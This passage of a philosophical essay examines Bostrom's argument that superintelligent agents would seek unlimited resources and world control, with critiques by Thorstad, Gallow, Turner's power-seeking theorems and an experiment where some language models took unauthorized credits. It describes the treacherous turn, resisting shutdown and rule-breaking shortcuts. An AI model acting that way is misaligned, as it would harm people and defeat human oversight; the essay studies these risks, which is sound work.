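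Bostrom writes early in the paper that superintelligent agents "could be extremely powerful", and in his last sentence that they "might be able to leverage their superintelligence" into extreme power and influence, but he doesn't explain how. In section 2.5 he assumes the technology is available, using phrases such as "with mature technology" and "once von Neumann probes can be built". This is reasonable for asking what an agent would do with such technology, but it doesn't show that the agent would have it.

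Stipulating that the agent has no rivals is also fine. Physics students learn something true by studying balls rolling down frictionless slopes. They go wrong only if they forget friction when predicting how far a real ball will roll.

The conclusion that a superintelligence would control the world is trivial if the superintelligence is a singleton, because a singleton is by definition in a position to determine global policy. For a superintelligence that is not a singleton, the conclusion would be substantial and frightening, but the paper gives no argument for it. The word "singleton" can make the step from subgoals to world control look shorter than it is, because calling a superintelligence a singleton already assumes that control.

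### The conditional and unconditional readings

On the conditional reading, Bostrom claims only that a superintelligence would expand without limit if it already had no rivals. On the unconditional reading, he predicts that a superintelligence would come to control the world.

The best evidence for the conditional reading is that Bostrom, after describing the expanding sphere of probes, uses the phrase "By contrast" to introduce agents that lack cheap technology or have competitors. He would have no contrast to draw if he meant his conclusion to cover every superintelligence. In section 2.3, he also calls the agent that might gain a decisive advantage a "special case", which supports the same reading.

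The unconditional reading has some support too. According to the abstract, sufficiently intelligent agents "will pursue" similar intermediate goals, with no mention of rivals. Even in section 2.5, Bostrom sometimes writes just "a superintelligence", as when he argues that one interested only in its home planet would still want the resources of the wider cosmos. He also aims, according to the abstract, to point out "some potential dangers in building such an agent", and it would be strange to warn builders about an agent that exists only by stipulation. A reader could reasonably think that Bostrom expects a real superintelligence to end up in the singleton's position, or at least fears that it might.

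Bostrom may well have believed this, but he never predicts it outright. The closest sentences are hedged with "potentially" and "might be able to", so the paper doesn't support the unconditional reading. The conditional reading is clearly right about sections 2.4 and 2.5.

The Conclusion doesn't fit either reading well, because it covers a broader class of agents than singletons but makes a much weaker claim about them. Bostrom writes that "we cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence with a goal like calculating pi would limit its activities so as not to materially infringe on human interests. This warning requires evidence of a realistic chance of infringement, but it doesn't predict infringement. The word "blithely" also allows for someone to examine a particular AI and its circumstances and conclude that it would limit itself in this way.

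A superintelligence could also infringe on human interests without controlling the world. It might divert a city's electricity to its calculations and be switched off a week later, after doing a lot of damage. This kind of conclusion doesn't require the no-rivals premise, which is perhaps why Bostrom left it out.

One early reader understood the paper this way in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), a blog post from the month before the paper appeared in the journal. The post attributes to Bostrom an implicit "Unfriendliness Thesis" in addition to the two theses he names: some intermediate goals are unfriendly to humans, so even a superintelligence with a seemingly benign final goal "can do things that are unfriendly to human existence". The post never mentions singletons, and this thesis doesn't depend on them because it only concerns what a superintelligence *can* do.

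### How would an agent become a singleton?

Bostrom describes what a singleton would want but not how an agent becomes one, so we can't infer from his description whether any agent will.

The older note that Bostrom cites, *What is a Singleton?*, partly explains how a singleton could arise. It calls a singleton a plausible outcome if "a single agency" gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology. The leader could then use its superior technology to stop others from catching up. But the agency need not be a machine. When Bostrom discusses the danger of extreme inequality, the ones who gain the decisive advantage are a state, an elite group or an individual, and superintelligence is an example of the technology they might have. A government that controls a superintelligence is a very different outcome from a superintelligence that has escaped its government's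 control, and the note gives little reason to expect one over the other.

In the note, Bostrom also proposes a "singleton hypothesis", which says that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thinks it more likely true than not. The hypothesis covers every type of singleton, so his opinion of it can't be applied to the 2012 argument. One of his reasons is the long historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international organisations, which points towards a world government much more than towards a machine that rules alone. The hypothesis could even come true in a way that makes rule by a machine less likely. If humanity formed a strong world republic before anyone built a superintelligence, the singleton hypothesis would be true, but any superintelligence built afterwards would face a very powerful opponent.

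The convergence thesis alone does not bridge the gap. If a singleton can gather resources without limit, then an agent that isn't yet a singleton has a reason to want to be one. But it may still have good reason not to try, because the attempt could fail and leave it worse off than before, perhaps switched off. Bostrom does not weigh that risk anywhere in the paper.

### Threats to eliminate, and nobody left to make them

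In the Conclusion, Bostrom says the same agent has reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate potential threats, but it isn't obvious that any one agent in the paper has both reasons at once. His argument for unlimited acquisition assumed an agent with no significant rivals, which would have few threats left to eliminate. An agent with dangerous opponents has strong reason to eliminate them, but Bostrom has said only that acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile for agents in competition.

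Bostrom could reply that the threats are only potential. A singleton faces no *significant* rivals now, but people who can't resist it today might build a second superintelligence in ten years. This reply is fair, but it fits the 2005 definition better than the 2012 one. Under the 2005 definition, a singleton can suppress any challenge, so it makes sense for it to keep doing so. The 2012 definition requires only that it have no challengers, so the reply concedes that its position might not last.

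The more natural reply is that the two reasons apply at different times, because the agent eliminates its opponents first and expands afterwards. Most readers of the paper probably imagine something like this. But then the arguments of section 2.5 apply only after the struggle is over, and people most need to know about the struggle itself, since that is when they could still do something.

A singleton might also harm people it did not regard as a threat, because it wanted their land, their energy or the matter in their bodies. The conditional reading is not very comforting here. If a superintelligence with a goal like calculating pi ever had no rivals, Bostrom gives a fairly good argument that it would use whatever it could reach, starting with the Earth.

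### The same material in the 2014 book

Bostrom reprinted most of the paper, with small changes, as chapter 7 of *Superintelligence* (2014), and kept the title "The superintelligent will". The order of the book's chapters shows that he knew what else a takeover argument needed. Chapter 4 discusses how quickly a machine could go from roughly human intelligence to something far greater. Chapter 5 discusses whether one project could get far enough ahead to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", and whether it would use this to form a singleton. Chapter 6 opens by supposing that a superintelligence wants control of the world for some reason, and asks whether it could get it. He doesn't consider what the superintelligence would want until chapter 7.

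The book contains both definitions of a singleton. Chapter 5 again defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level, which could be a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI, a strong set of global norms or even "an alien overlord". Chapter 7 repeats the 2012 definition word for word. By then, readers of the book have had two chapters on how an agent might come to have no rivals, while readers of the paper have only a footnote.

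An agent has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". It could have this advantage while its rivals still existed, because it need only be able to defeat them. The concept therefore describes a stage missing between sections 2.3 and 2.4 of the paper. It also removes most of the tension over threats, because the agent still has opponents but can eliminate them with little risk. Once it has done so, it is a singleton and can expand as section 2.5 describes.

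Bostrom combines these ideas in chapter 8, where he asks whether the default outcome is doom. He admits that loose links between intelligence and values, and the convergence of instrumental goals, "do not matter much" for weak agents, which are easy to control and can do little damage. He then argues that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it form a singleton and shape the future of life from Earth. What it did then would depend on its goals, and by the orthogonality thesis it could easily have a goal like calculating the decimals of pi. With such a goal, it would probably have instrumental reasons to acquire resources without limit. People are made of useful atoms and need many local resources to survive, so humanity could easily, and quickly, become extinct.

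This is a much better argument for worrying about world control than anything in the 2012 paper. It starts with the agent's advantage, so it no longer depends entirely on the phrase "in many situations", and the reader knows which situation Bostrom has in mind. He still presents it only as "the outlines of an argument" with "some loose ends". Those hedges matter because the argument works only if all its claims are true. Suppose someone thinks it 60 percent likely that the first superintelligence gains the advantage, 60 percent likely that such an agent has an alien goal, and 60 percent likely that an agent with both would seek resources without limit. The chance of all three is about 22 percent, which is alarming but still means that the catastrophe probably won't happen.

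The wording changed in a few places between the paper and the book:

| Subject | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| What the first superintelligence might gain | "a decisive advantage" | "a decisive strategic advantage" |
| Building an AI that only calculates pi | "probably technically easier" | "in fact technically a lot easier" |
| What the convergence thesis does | "suggests that we cannot blithely assume" | "entails that we cannot blithely assume" |
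| People as possible threats and certain resources | in a footnote | in the main text |
| The overall warning | "some potential dangers in building such an agent" | "a plausible default outcome" is "existential catastrophe" |

Nearly all the changes make the danger sound greater. "Entails" is an odd choice, because a thesis about what many agents are likely to do can't entail much about one agent, although here it only has to entail that we shouldn't be complacent. Bostrom barely changed the caveat about competing superintelligences. Even after the chapters on strategic advantage, he wrote that the strategic considerations, which nobody fully understood, might importantly qualify his examples.

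In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom also developed the paper's "sinister turn" into the "treacherous turn". An AI cooperates while it is weak, but once it is strong enough it "strikes, forms a singleton" and starts to optimise the world for its own final values. In the paper, the turn could come whenever the agent expected, for any reason, to do better by destroying humanity, whereas in the book it comes when human opposition has become ineffectual. The agent's behaviour in the book therefore depends directly on the balance of power between it and everyone else, a link the paper's Conclusion leaves vague.

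Bostrom makes the unconditional claim in the book's preface, where he writes that an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, and that "our fate would be sealed". He doesn't mention rivals or a decisive lead. On the next page he warns that many points in the book are probably wrong, but this prediction is still more sweeping than any in the paper.

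### How later writers retell the step

Later writers who reconstruct the book's argument don't agree on where the control comes from. Benthall's first proposition in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) is that a system with sufficient intelligence relative to others "will have" a decisive strategic advantage and will determine the fate of the world and the universe. Bostrom wrote that the first superintelligence "might" gain this advantage, and he treated whether it would use the advantage as a further question. Benthall accepts the proposition provisionally to concentrate on whether a machine could rapidly make itself more intelligent, which he doubts.

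Benthall also uses the convergence thesis differently, to show that a machine will want to improve its own intelligence, which then brings it control. Resource acquisition plays little part in his argument. The argument corresponds to section 2.3 of the 2012 paper, where better reasoning might lead to a decisive advantage, and has little to do with section 2.5, where the agent already has no rivals. The 2012 paper thus connects Bostrom's subgoals to world control in two ways. Bostrom gives one hedged sentence to how an agent might achieve control through cognitive enhancement. He spends several pages on resource acquisition, but the agent in that discussion has control from the start.

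Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a text diagram of the book's central argument, derives the takeover from the orthogonality thesis, the convergence thesis, and a third premise, which he calls "Superpower" and attributes to chapter 6. The third premise is that a superintelligence would have both the intellect and the physical power to take control of everything useful on Earth, people included. Betz is right to separate this from the convergence thesis, since wanting resources doesn't provide the means of getting them. But he has no separate premise about rivals, whereas Bostrom starts his own summary in chapter 8 with the advantage of being first. Without that advantage, the argument has trouble if there are two superintelligences, because each might be able to seize everything on Earth if the other didn't exist, but they can't both do it.

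Some recent papers drop the conditions. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises the worry in Bostrom's book by stating that if humans consist of useful resources, or use resources that a superintelligence wants, "it will simply take them for its own". In the book, this "could easily" happen after the first superintelligence has gained a decisive strategic advantage. The word "simply" makes the seizure sound effortless, which it would be only if nobody could resist the superintelligence.

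*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which is critical of takeover scenarios, describes their reasoning in much the same way. Because the AI is superintelligent, "we may assume" that it has achieved all its instrumental goals, "such as superhuman power". It names Bostrom's 2012 paper among the sources of the convergence thesis on which these scenarios rely. This is a fair account of how people use the paper. But Bostrom stipulates that the singleton has no rivals; he doesn't infer its power from its intelligence. A critic who overlooks this will attack an inference he didn't make and miss the weaker point in his case, his lack of any argument for the stipulation.

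*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) repeats the Conclusion most closely. It says that even an agent whose only aim is to calculate digits of pi would have reason to "acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate potential threats", since having more resources helps it achieve its goal. The example and most of the wording are Bostrom's, but the paper leaves out "in many situations" and "if possible" and doesn't mention a singleton. It keeps "situations" when it states the convergence thesis a few sentences earlier, so the omission may only be for brevity.

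This is an unfortunate point to compress in Pierucci and colleagues' paper. They propose to govern large groups of interacting AI agents from outside, using monitoring, rewards and sanctions to make following the rules each agent's best option. This can work only if an agent's reasons for grabbing resources depend on its situation, including who is watching and what they can do about it. Bostrom considered this kind of arrangement in his Conclusion and warned against relying on it, because the agent's situation might one day change.

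## The motive premise: from useful subgoals to the pursuit of total control

A superintelligence that could take control of the world might not want to. The motive premise is that it would want to, because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad tests this inference on himself. More money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

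The example shows how much Thorstad's three versions of the convergence thesis differ. Goal Realization is true of him because money would be useful to him, and Goal Pursuit is true of him because he hopes his employer will pay him every month. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that an agent would seek so much that its success would permanently disempower humanity, is false of him and almost everyone else. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most don't find world domination appealing.

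The difference between Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit hardly matters for a singleton, because an agent that nobody can resist might end up using the whole Earth just by continuing to collect resources. But an agent that would have to take control from people needs a much stronger motive, so Bostrom would need Catastrophic Goal Pursuit to predict that it would try.

Even this claim doesn't require the agent to want to rule anybody. An electricity company that floods a valley for a reservoir doesn't want to govern the villagers, but they still lose their homes. So it is only slightly reassuring that most people find world domination unappealing. The villagers are safe if the company cares about them or if a court can stop it. Thorstad's scruples protect the bank in the same way, but his example doesn't show whether a machine would have scruples.

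An agent without scruples may still find power not worth the trouble. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow points out that a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Similarly, if an AI only wanted to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources first would delay the delivery. Some people have replied to Gallow that acquiring things would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks minor is already assuming something about its desires.

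This answer is right about the milk example but less convincing for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. Such an agent measures what it gives up in paperclips, and better technology would let it open a mine while giving up fewer of them. In most of Bostrom's examples, the agent likewise has no deadline and no point at which it has enough.

### Seeking power and taking all of it

In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treated the pursuit of power and the loss of human control as separate steps. Thorstad sets out Carlsmith's argument as six claims about the years up to 2070. In this argument, a "misaligned" system is one whose objectives lead it to behave in ways people did not intend.

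1. Possibility: it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. Incentives: people will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build aligned agents than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Power-seeking: some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. Disempowerment: the problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
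6. Catastrophe: this loss will be an existential catastrophe.

An AI system could seek power without disempowering humanity. It might blackmail officials and steal computing time for years without coming close to running the world. Bostrom's 2012 Conclusion goes straight from an agent's goal to unlimited resources, so it doesn't account for such limited but serious harm.

Carlsmith also needs only *some* misaligned systems to seek power, whereas Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns "a wide range of intelligent agents". This makes his argument harder to refute, since it is compatible with any number of well-behaved machines. But no one can work out which systems will misbehave from a general thesis about what is useful, so he also needs evidence about the systems people will build. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini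 report that Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10 percent.

In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung moves directly from usefulness to motive, reasoning that misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity "because disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals". The same inference fails in the case of Thorstad and the bank. It could still succeed for machines that were misaligned badly enough, but then the argument depends on how badly misaligned they are as well as on usefulness.

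It is also unclear what humanity would necessarily lose if AI systems gained power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks what has to be true for people to lose power as a result of AI systems gaining it. According to Thorstad, Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that many cases of it could fall well short of existential catastrophe. Gallow makes the related point that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's own ends effectively, a machine could gain power without humanity losing an equal amount. For example, a machine that settled an uninhabited moon would gain a great deal of power, but people on Earth might lose none.

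### How wrong would the goals have to be?

Almost any machine will be misaligned to some degree. Thorstad imagines one that values green tea slightly more than it should, a flaw that would pose little danger. He suggests two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough to motivate an agent to disempower people. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", the agent may give that harm a fair amount of weight, but it values something else so much that an achievable quantity of that thing outweighs the harm.

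Swamping is easier if the agent can expand into space. Suppose it counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of one million units and each galaxy it uses as a gain of one. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that fast probes could reach 4.13 billion galaxies, so the loss would be about 0.02 percent of the possible gain. The loss would outweigh the gain only if the agent gave human power more than 4,000 times as much weight, or if its desire for galaxies leveled off. This is probably the best argument for the motive premise, because it applies even to an agent that cares about people. But it works only if the agent has to disempower humanity to get the galaxies.

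Training might produce an agent with goals like these. Drawing on work by Richard Ngo and others, Bales and colleagues describe two ways that training can go wrong. In reward misspecification, the designers reward the wrong thing. For example, a system rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect points instead of winning. In goal misgeneralization, the designers reward the right thing, but the system learns a goal that fits the reward only in training. For example, a system that learned to gather apples and avoid monsters also learned to pick up shields, and it kept collecting them where there were no monsters. Bales and colleagues add that a system might appear safe during development and become dangerous only after deployment.

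Thorstad doubts that such mistakes will become as large as the argument requires. He thinks they are typical of simple systems whose designers have to write the goal as a formula, and that language models understand a great deal about morality. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons.

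This is good evidence against the old picture of AI as a genie that takes every wish literally, but much weaker evidence about what a powerful system would do, because a system can identify what people want without having the goal of providing it. Thorstad notes that a machine that aimed to disempower people would be unlikely to tell them. The boat and shield examples show that training can produce the wrong goal, but they don't settle the question for the other side either. The shield collector only wasted time, and nobody knows what it would have given up for another shield.

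### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace guesses about goals with a proof. They used a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between a fixed set of states. A reward function defines the reward the agent gets in each state, and an optimal agent follows a plan that brings the most reward over time.

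Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room and stay forever in any one of three spots. It is very patient, so only its final position matters. The four possible endings have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, which allows 24 arrangements. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of them, and one of the spots in the room has it in the other 18. The agent therefore enters the room in three-quarters of the cases, although nobody gave it a desire to survive.

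When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour staying on, they are counting the ways to rearrange any given reward function's rewards among the states. They prove that, under certain conditions, at least as many of these rearrangements favour the option with more possibilities as favour the other. The main idea is that if shutdown is the best ending, swapping its reward with that of one spot in the room makes the room the better choice. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours the room, and if the room is larger, some reward functions that favour it are left unpaired.

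They also define power numerically, as the average of how well an agent could do from a given state across many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the state and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient agents. *V*\* is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a patient agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. In the room, its power is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

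An agent with more power in this sense has more ways to do well, but it doesn't necessarily have more control over anybody. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase would permanently reduce the robot's options, so under most reward functions the optimal choice is not to break it right away. The reasoning that leads a machine to avoid its off switch can also lead it to avoid damaging the objects around it.

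An optimal agent does not always choose the more powerful position. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats a counterexample from the earlier paper in which one move leads to a position with power 3/4 and another to a position with power 2/3, but the second move is optimal twice as often. The choice is similar to one between a distant junction with roads to three towns and a nearby road to two of them. The junction offers more choice, but a driver has no reason to go there unless she wants to reach the third town.

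### From the off switch to world control

Turner and colleagues warn that their results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power, because the theorem is about optimal agents in finite models and trained systems are rarely optimal. They do conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents around them. Thorstad raises three objections to using the theorem in this way.

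He calls one of them premise shifting. The theorem shows that many agents would avoid shutdown. In a takeover argument, this point comes in at a later step, to explain why people couldn't simply switch off a machine that was already trying to disempower them. It doesn't explain why the machine would try. The objection is right that the theorem doesn't prove Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Turner and colleagues hardly dispute this, since they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. But avoiding shutdown is still relevant to motive, because an agent that wants to keep running has a reason to disable its off switch, and perhaps to stop anyone from building another. How much control this would take depends on how determined and capable the people trying to stop it are.

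The objection from threat durability is that a real danger shouldn't be easy to fix. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, and where it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If a nine-state Dreamland replaces shutdown in the example, the best of the twelve endings will be in Dreamland three-quarters of the time. By the theorem's standard of "most", machines would then tend to enter Dreamland. If that is true, engineers can easily fix the problem by adding a Dreamland. It may be false because a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, but in that case the number of states isn't a good guide to what the agent would do.

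Nobody should expect Dreamland to work as a safety measure, so the useful part of the objection is the other half of the dilemma, which shows that the result depends on how the modeller divides up the world. Splitting shutdown into nine states changes the count without changing anything a paperclip maker cares about. A defender can reply that the world outside really does offer more of what most goals are about, such as matter and time. This is sensible, but it is Bostrom's original informal argument, and the theorem adds little to it.

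Thorstad's remaining objection, the motivational inertness of involution, is that an agent acts on the values it has, even if most rearrangements of its reward function would favour something else. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to be a criminal.

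How much this helps with machines depends on their training. The count of rearrangements would be quite informative if training gave machines values more or less at random, but irrelevant if it reliably gave them roughly the values that people intended. Turner and colleagues concede that some reward functions are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones, but think it may be hard to find any that don't encourage dangerous power-seeking. The theorem can't settle the question, because nothing in it represents training.

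### Desires drawn at random

Gallow asks what we should expect a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, to do if we know nothing about her desires. Her desires assign a number to each complete way the world could turn out, and Gallow draws these numbers at random under three conditions. Every outcome's number has the same expected value. Each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as the same distance below it. Learning how much Sia likes some outcomes reveals nothing about how much she likes the others.

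In a single choice between two acts, such as seizing a power station or watering a plant, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. With more options, some can be likelier than others. If Sia may also care about which act she performs, each of *n* options has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being preferred. That minimum is 25 percent for three options, 12.5 percent for four, and about 0.2 percent for ten.

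Gallow does find three biases. One is that Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance. If the random numbers follow the same bell curve for every outcome, the expected value of an act varies from one possible Sia to another in proportion to √(∑*p*²), where each *p* is the probability of one outcome. This is 1 for an act with a certain result, about 0.71 for a coin toss between two results, and 0.5 for an even chance of four. Averaging over several outcomes pulls an act's value towards the middle, and an act in the middle is seldom the best or the worst one available.

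Sia also tends to favour choices that lead to more choices. Suppose she sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. The first is her favourite only one time in ten, so she will wait on the first day nine times out of ten. The effect is much the same as in the room with three spots.

Her third bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose Sia can either choose between *a* and *b* with her present desires or adopt new ones that will make her choose *a*. She gets whichever outcome she likes better if she keeps her desires, while changing them guarantees *a* together with the fact that she has changed. She is therefore comparing the higher of two random values with a third, and if all three come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three. This supports Bostrom's claim about goal-content integrity, at least in many simple decisions. In *A Timing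 Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further than Gallow and deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals at all.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. Sia might even find enhancement less attractive than other options, because she can't predict what she will choose once she is smarter. Favouring options that lead to further choices isn't the same as a survival instinct. Suppose she can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if she lives. All else equal, she is more likely to start by playing Russian roulette, because it leads to more decisions.

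Even the biases he does find are easy to overstate. People who pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Sia could likewise be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being at all likely to exterminate anyone.

The weak point in Gallow's argument is the assumption that goals are drawn at random. He justifies it by the orthogonality thesis, but the thesis is only that intelligence can go with almost any goal, which doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely. Bales and colleagues object that the goals that matter are those future systems will actually have, which training and human intentions will constrain. Gallow accepts that this concern is fair but sets it aside.

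Gallow's third condition also rules out most of the agents Bostrom describes. If an agent prefers a million paperclips to a thousand, we can reasonably guess that it would like two million even more. But how much Sia likes one outcome is no guide to how much she likes another. Resources are useful to agents that want a lot of something, and very few of the possible Sias do. So Gallow has a strong case against deriving power-seeking from complete ignorance of an agent's goals, but a much weaker one against someone who expects AI systems to want large amounts of something. Gallow and Thorstad both say that this expectation needs an argument about what training produces. Neither claims to have shown that machines won't seek power, and Tarsney fairly describes their arguments as "primarily negative".

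### A little sunlight

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replies to some supporters of rapid AI development. They infer that a superintelligence would leave the Sun alone, or at least the sunlight that reaches Earth, because with billions of stars to choose from it would lose almost nothing by doing so. Earth takes up about one part in 2.2 billion of the sky as seen from the Sun, so leaving a gap in a shell of solar collectors to let daylight reach us would reduce the energy collected by that fraction. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77.18, and observes that Arnault would say no.

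The comparison isn't quite fair. Giving $77.18 to everyone on Earth would cost Arnault more than $600 billion, so he has to refuse nearly everyone even if he is fairly generous. Humanity would be the only applicant, or one of very few. It would also be asking to keep something it already has, and Arnault doesn't take $77 from strangers even though he refuses to give it to them.

Still, the reply succeeds against the inference it attacks, because an agent that cares nothing for people gains a little by taking their sunlight and loses nothing it values. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* makes the same point about abundance in general. *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the essay's version on the forum LessWrong, states explicitly that the machines will not spare the sunlight if "they don't care about you".

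The same arithmetic supports the opposite conclusion if the agent cares even a little about humanity. If it values humanity's survival at more than one two-billionth of the value it places on the Sun's whole output, it will leave the gap for Earth's sunlight. Human survival could then depend on whether training leaves the agent with any concern for people at all. That concern would also have to be for the right thing, since an agent that valued human bodies but not human lives might keep the bodies frozen.

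The agent would give up more than sunlight by leaving people alone, because people who kept their freedom could build another superintelligence. If the agent thought there was one chance in a thousand of this happening, and that the newcomer would take half of the agent's resources, its expected loss would be one part in 2,000, about a million times the loss from sunlight. An agent with a slight concern for humanity might therefore spare the Earth but still make sure that its inhabitants never built anything dangerous again. Letting people live takes much less kindness than letting them govern themselves, so the small amount of sunlight they use is a better argument against extinction than against a takeover.

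### What language models do when a shortcut helps

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested whether current systems break rules when doing so is useful. They gave ten language models seven office-like tasks on simulated computers. In one task, a cloud service was about to run short of budget. The model could reduce its usage and request an extension, or it could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each task came in eight versions, which varied factors such as monitoring, the stakes, and whether the shortcut was allowed. Each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

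The models took the shortcut, or one like it, in 86 runs (5.1 percent). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Blocking the official route made the biggest difference, raising the number from 4 in 210 runs to 37. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the shortcut was allowed, they took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it was useless than if it was useful. So usefulness seems to affect what some models do, which is modest evidence for Goal Pursuit. Many of them also behaved like Thorstad outside the bank. When the official route was blocked in the budget task, for example, GPT-5.5 reported that it was still short of credits and left the job unfinished.

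The experiment can't show much about total control. A model whose task requires 500 credits gains nothing by acquiring 500 million, and the tasks were short and involved no real people to overpower. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users, but such planning would have gained a model little in this setting. They also caution that their tests record behaviour, not the goals behind it, so the shortcuts alone do not confirm the convergence thesis.

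Evidence from other experiments has similar limits. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025, covering properties such as self-preservation, strategic deception and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. None of the studies was realistic enough for confident conclusions about deployed systems. Uuk and colleagues do not think this refutes the theoretical arguments, since the behaviour might appear only in more capable systems. They also note that responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic test for the most dangerous properties. A realistic test of the motive premise would require giving a machine a real opportunity to take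 over the world.

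## The capability premise: from better reasoning to power over the physical world

A sufficiently capable machine might not need anyone to give it the opportunity to reshape the world. The capability premise is that superior reasoning would bring it the means to do so, but in the 2012 paper Bostrom moves directly from reasoning to "mature technology" and interstellar probes. He comes closest to describing the steps in between when he remarks that a superintelligence might carry out its plans by "exploiting as-yet undiscovered physical phenomena". The machine would first have to discover those phenomena, which physicists usually do by building instruments and waiting for data.

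### Between the plan and the probe

Imagine that the superintelligence is a program in a rented data centre, and that it has just thought of a promising design for a nanotechnology factory. To get a working factory, it needs several things that better reasoning doesn't supply by itself:

- Knowledge that only experiments can provide. Thinking harder about known facts goes a long way, but it won't reveal how much dust lies between the galaxies, and Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for colonising space is very sensitive to that figure.
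- Manufacturing. Somebody has to make the first machine of a new kind with machines of the old kind, which may not be precise enough.
- Access to machines and people. A program can't pick up a screwdriver. It needs robots it can command or people who will do what it asks, along with money, premises and raw materials.
- Time. Concrete sets and cells divide at their own pace, however fast the program thinks.

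Better reasoning would help with all of these. A good engineer needs fewer prototypes than a bad one, and a persuasive engineer gets funding sooner. So the gap doesn't refute the capability premise, but it means the premise needs an argument about how much reasoning can help, which the 2012 paper doesn't give.

The paper's definition of superintelligence doesn't by itself show that the agent would have power over the physical world. The agent reasons far better than any human, but no single human can make a computer chip or a space rocket. Thousands of specialists make them together, using equipment that took decades to develop. An agent could be much cleverer than each specialist and still know less than all of them combined. Bostrom also says that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain", so his definition allows for an agent that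 is excellent at planning but very bad at chemistry.

### Six superpowers

Bostrom tries to fill the gap in chapter 6 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argues that humans dominate the Earth mainly because their brains have a slightly larger set of faculties than those of other animals. These faculties let people pass on what they learn, and the accumulated knowledge eventually allowed them to build spacecraft and hydrogen bombs. He thinks it plausible that anything much more intelligent than humans would also be extremely powerful, since it could accumulate knowledge and invent things much faster.

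The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to this reasoning in a review of the book. *Superintelligence 8*, the notes of an online reading group, quotes his point that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans appeared and brought no comparable gain in power. Davis suggests that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse.

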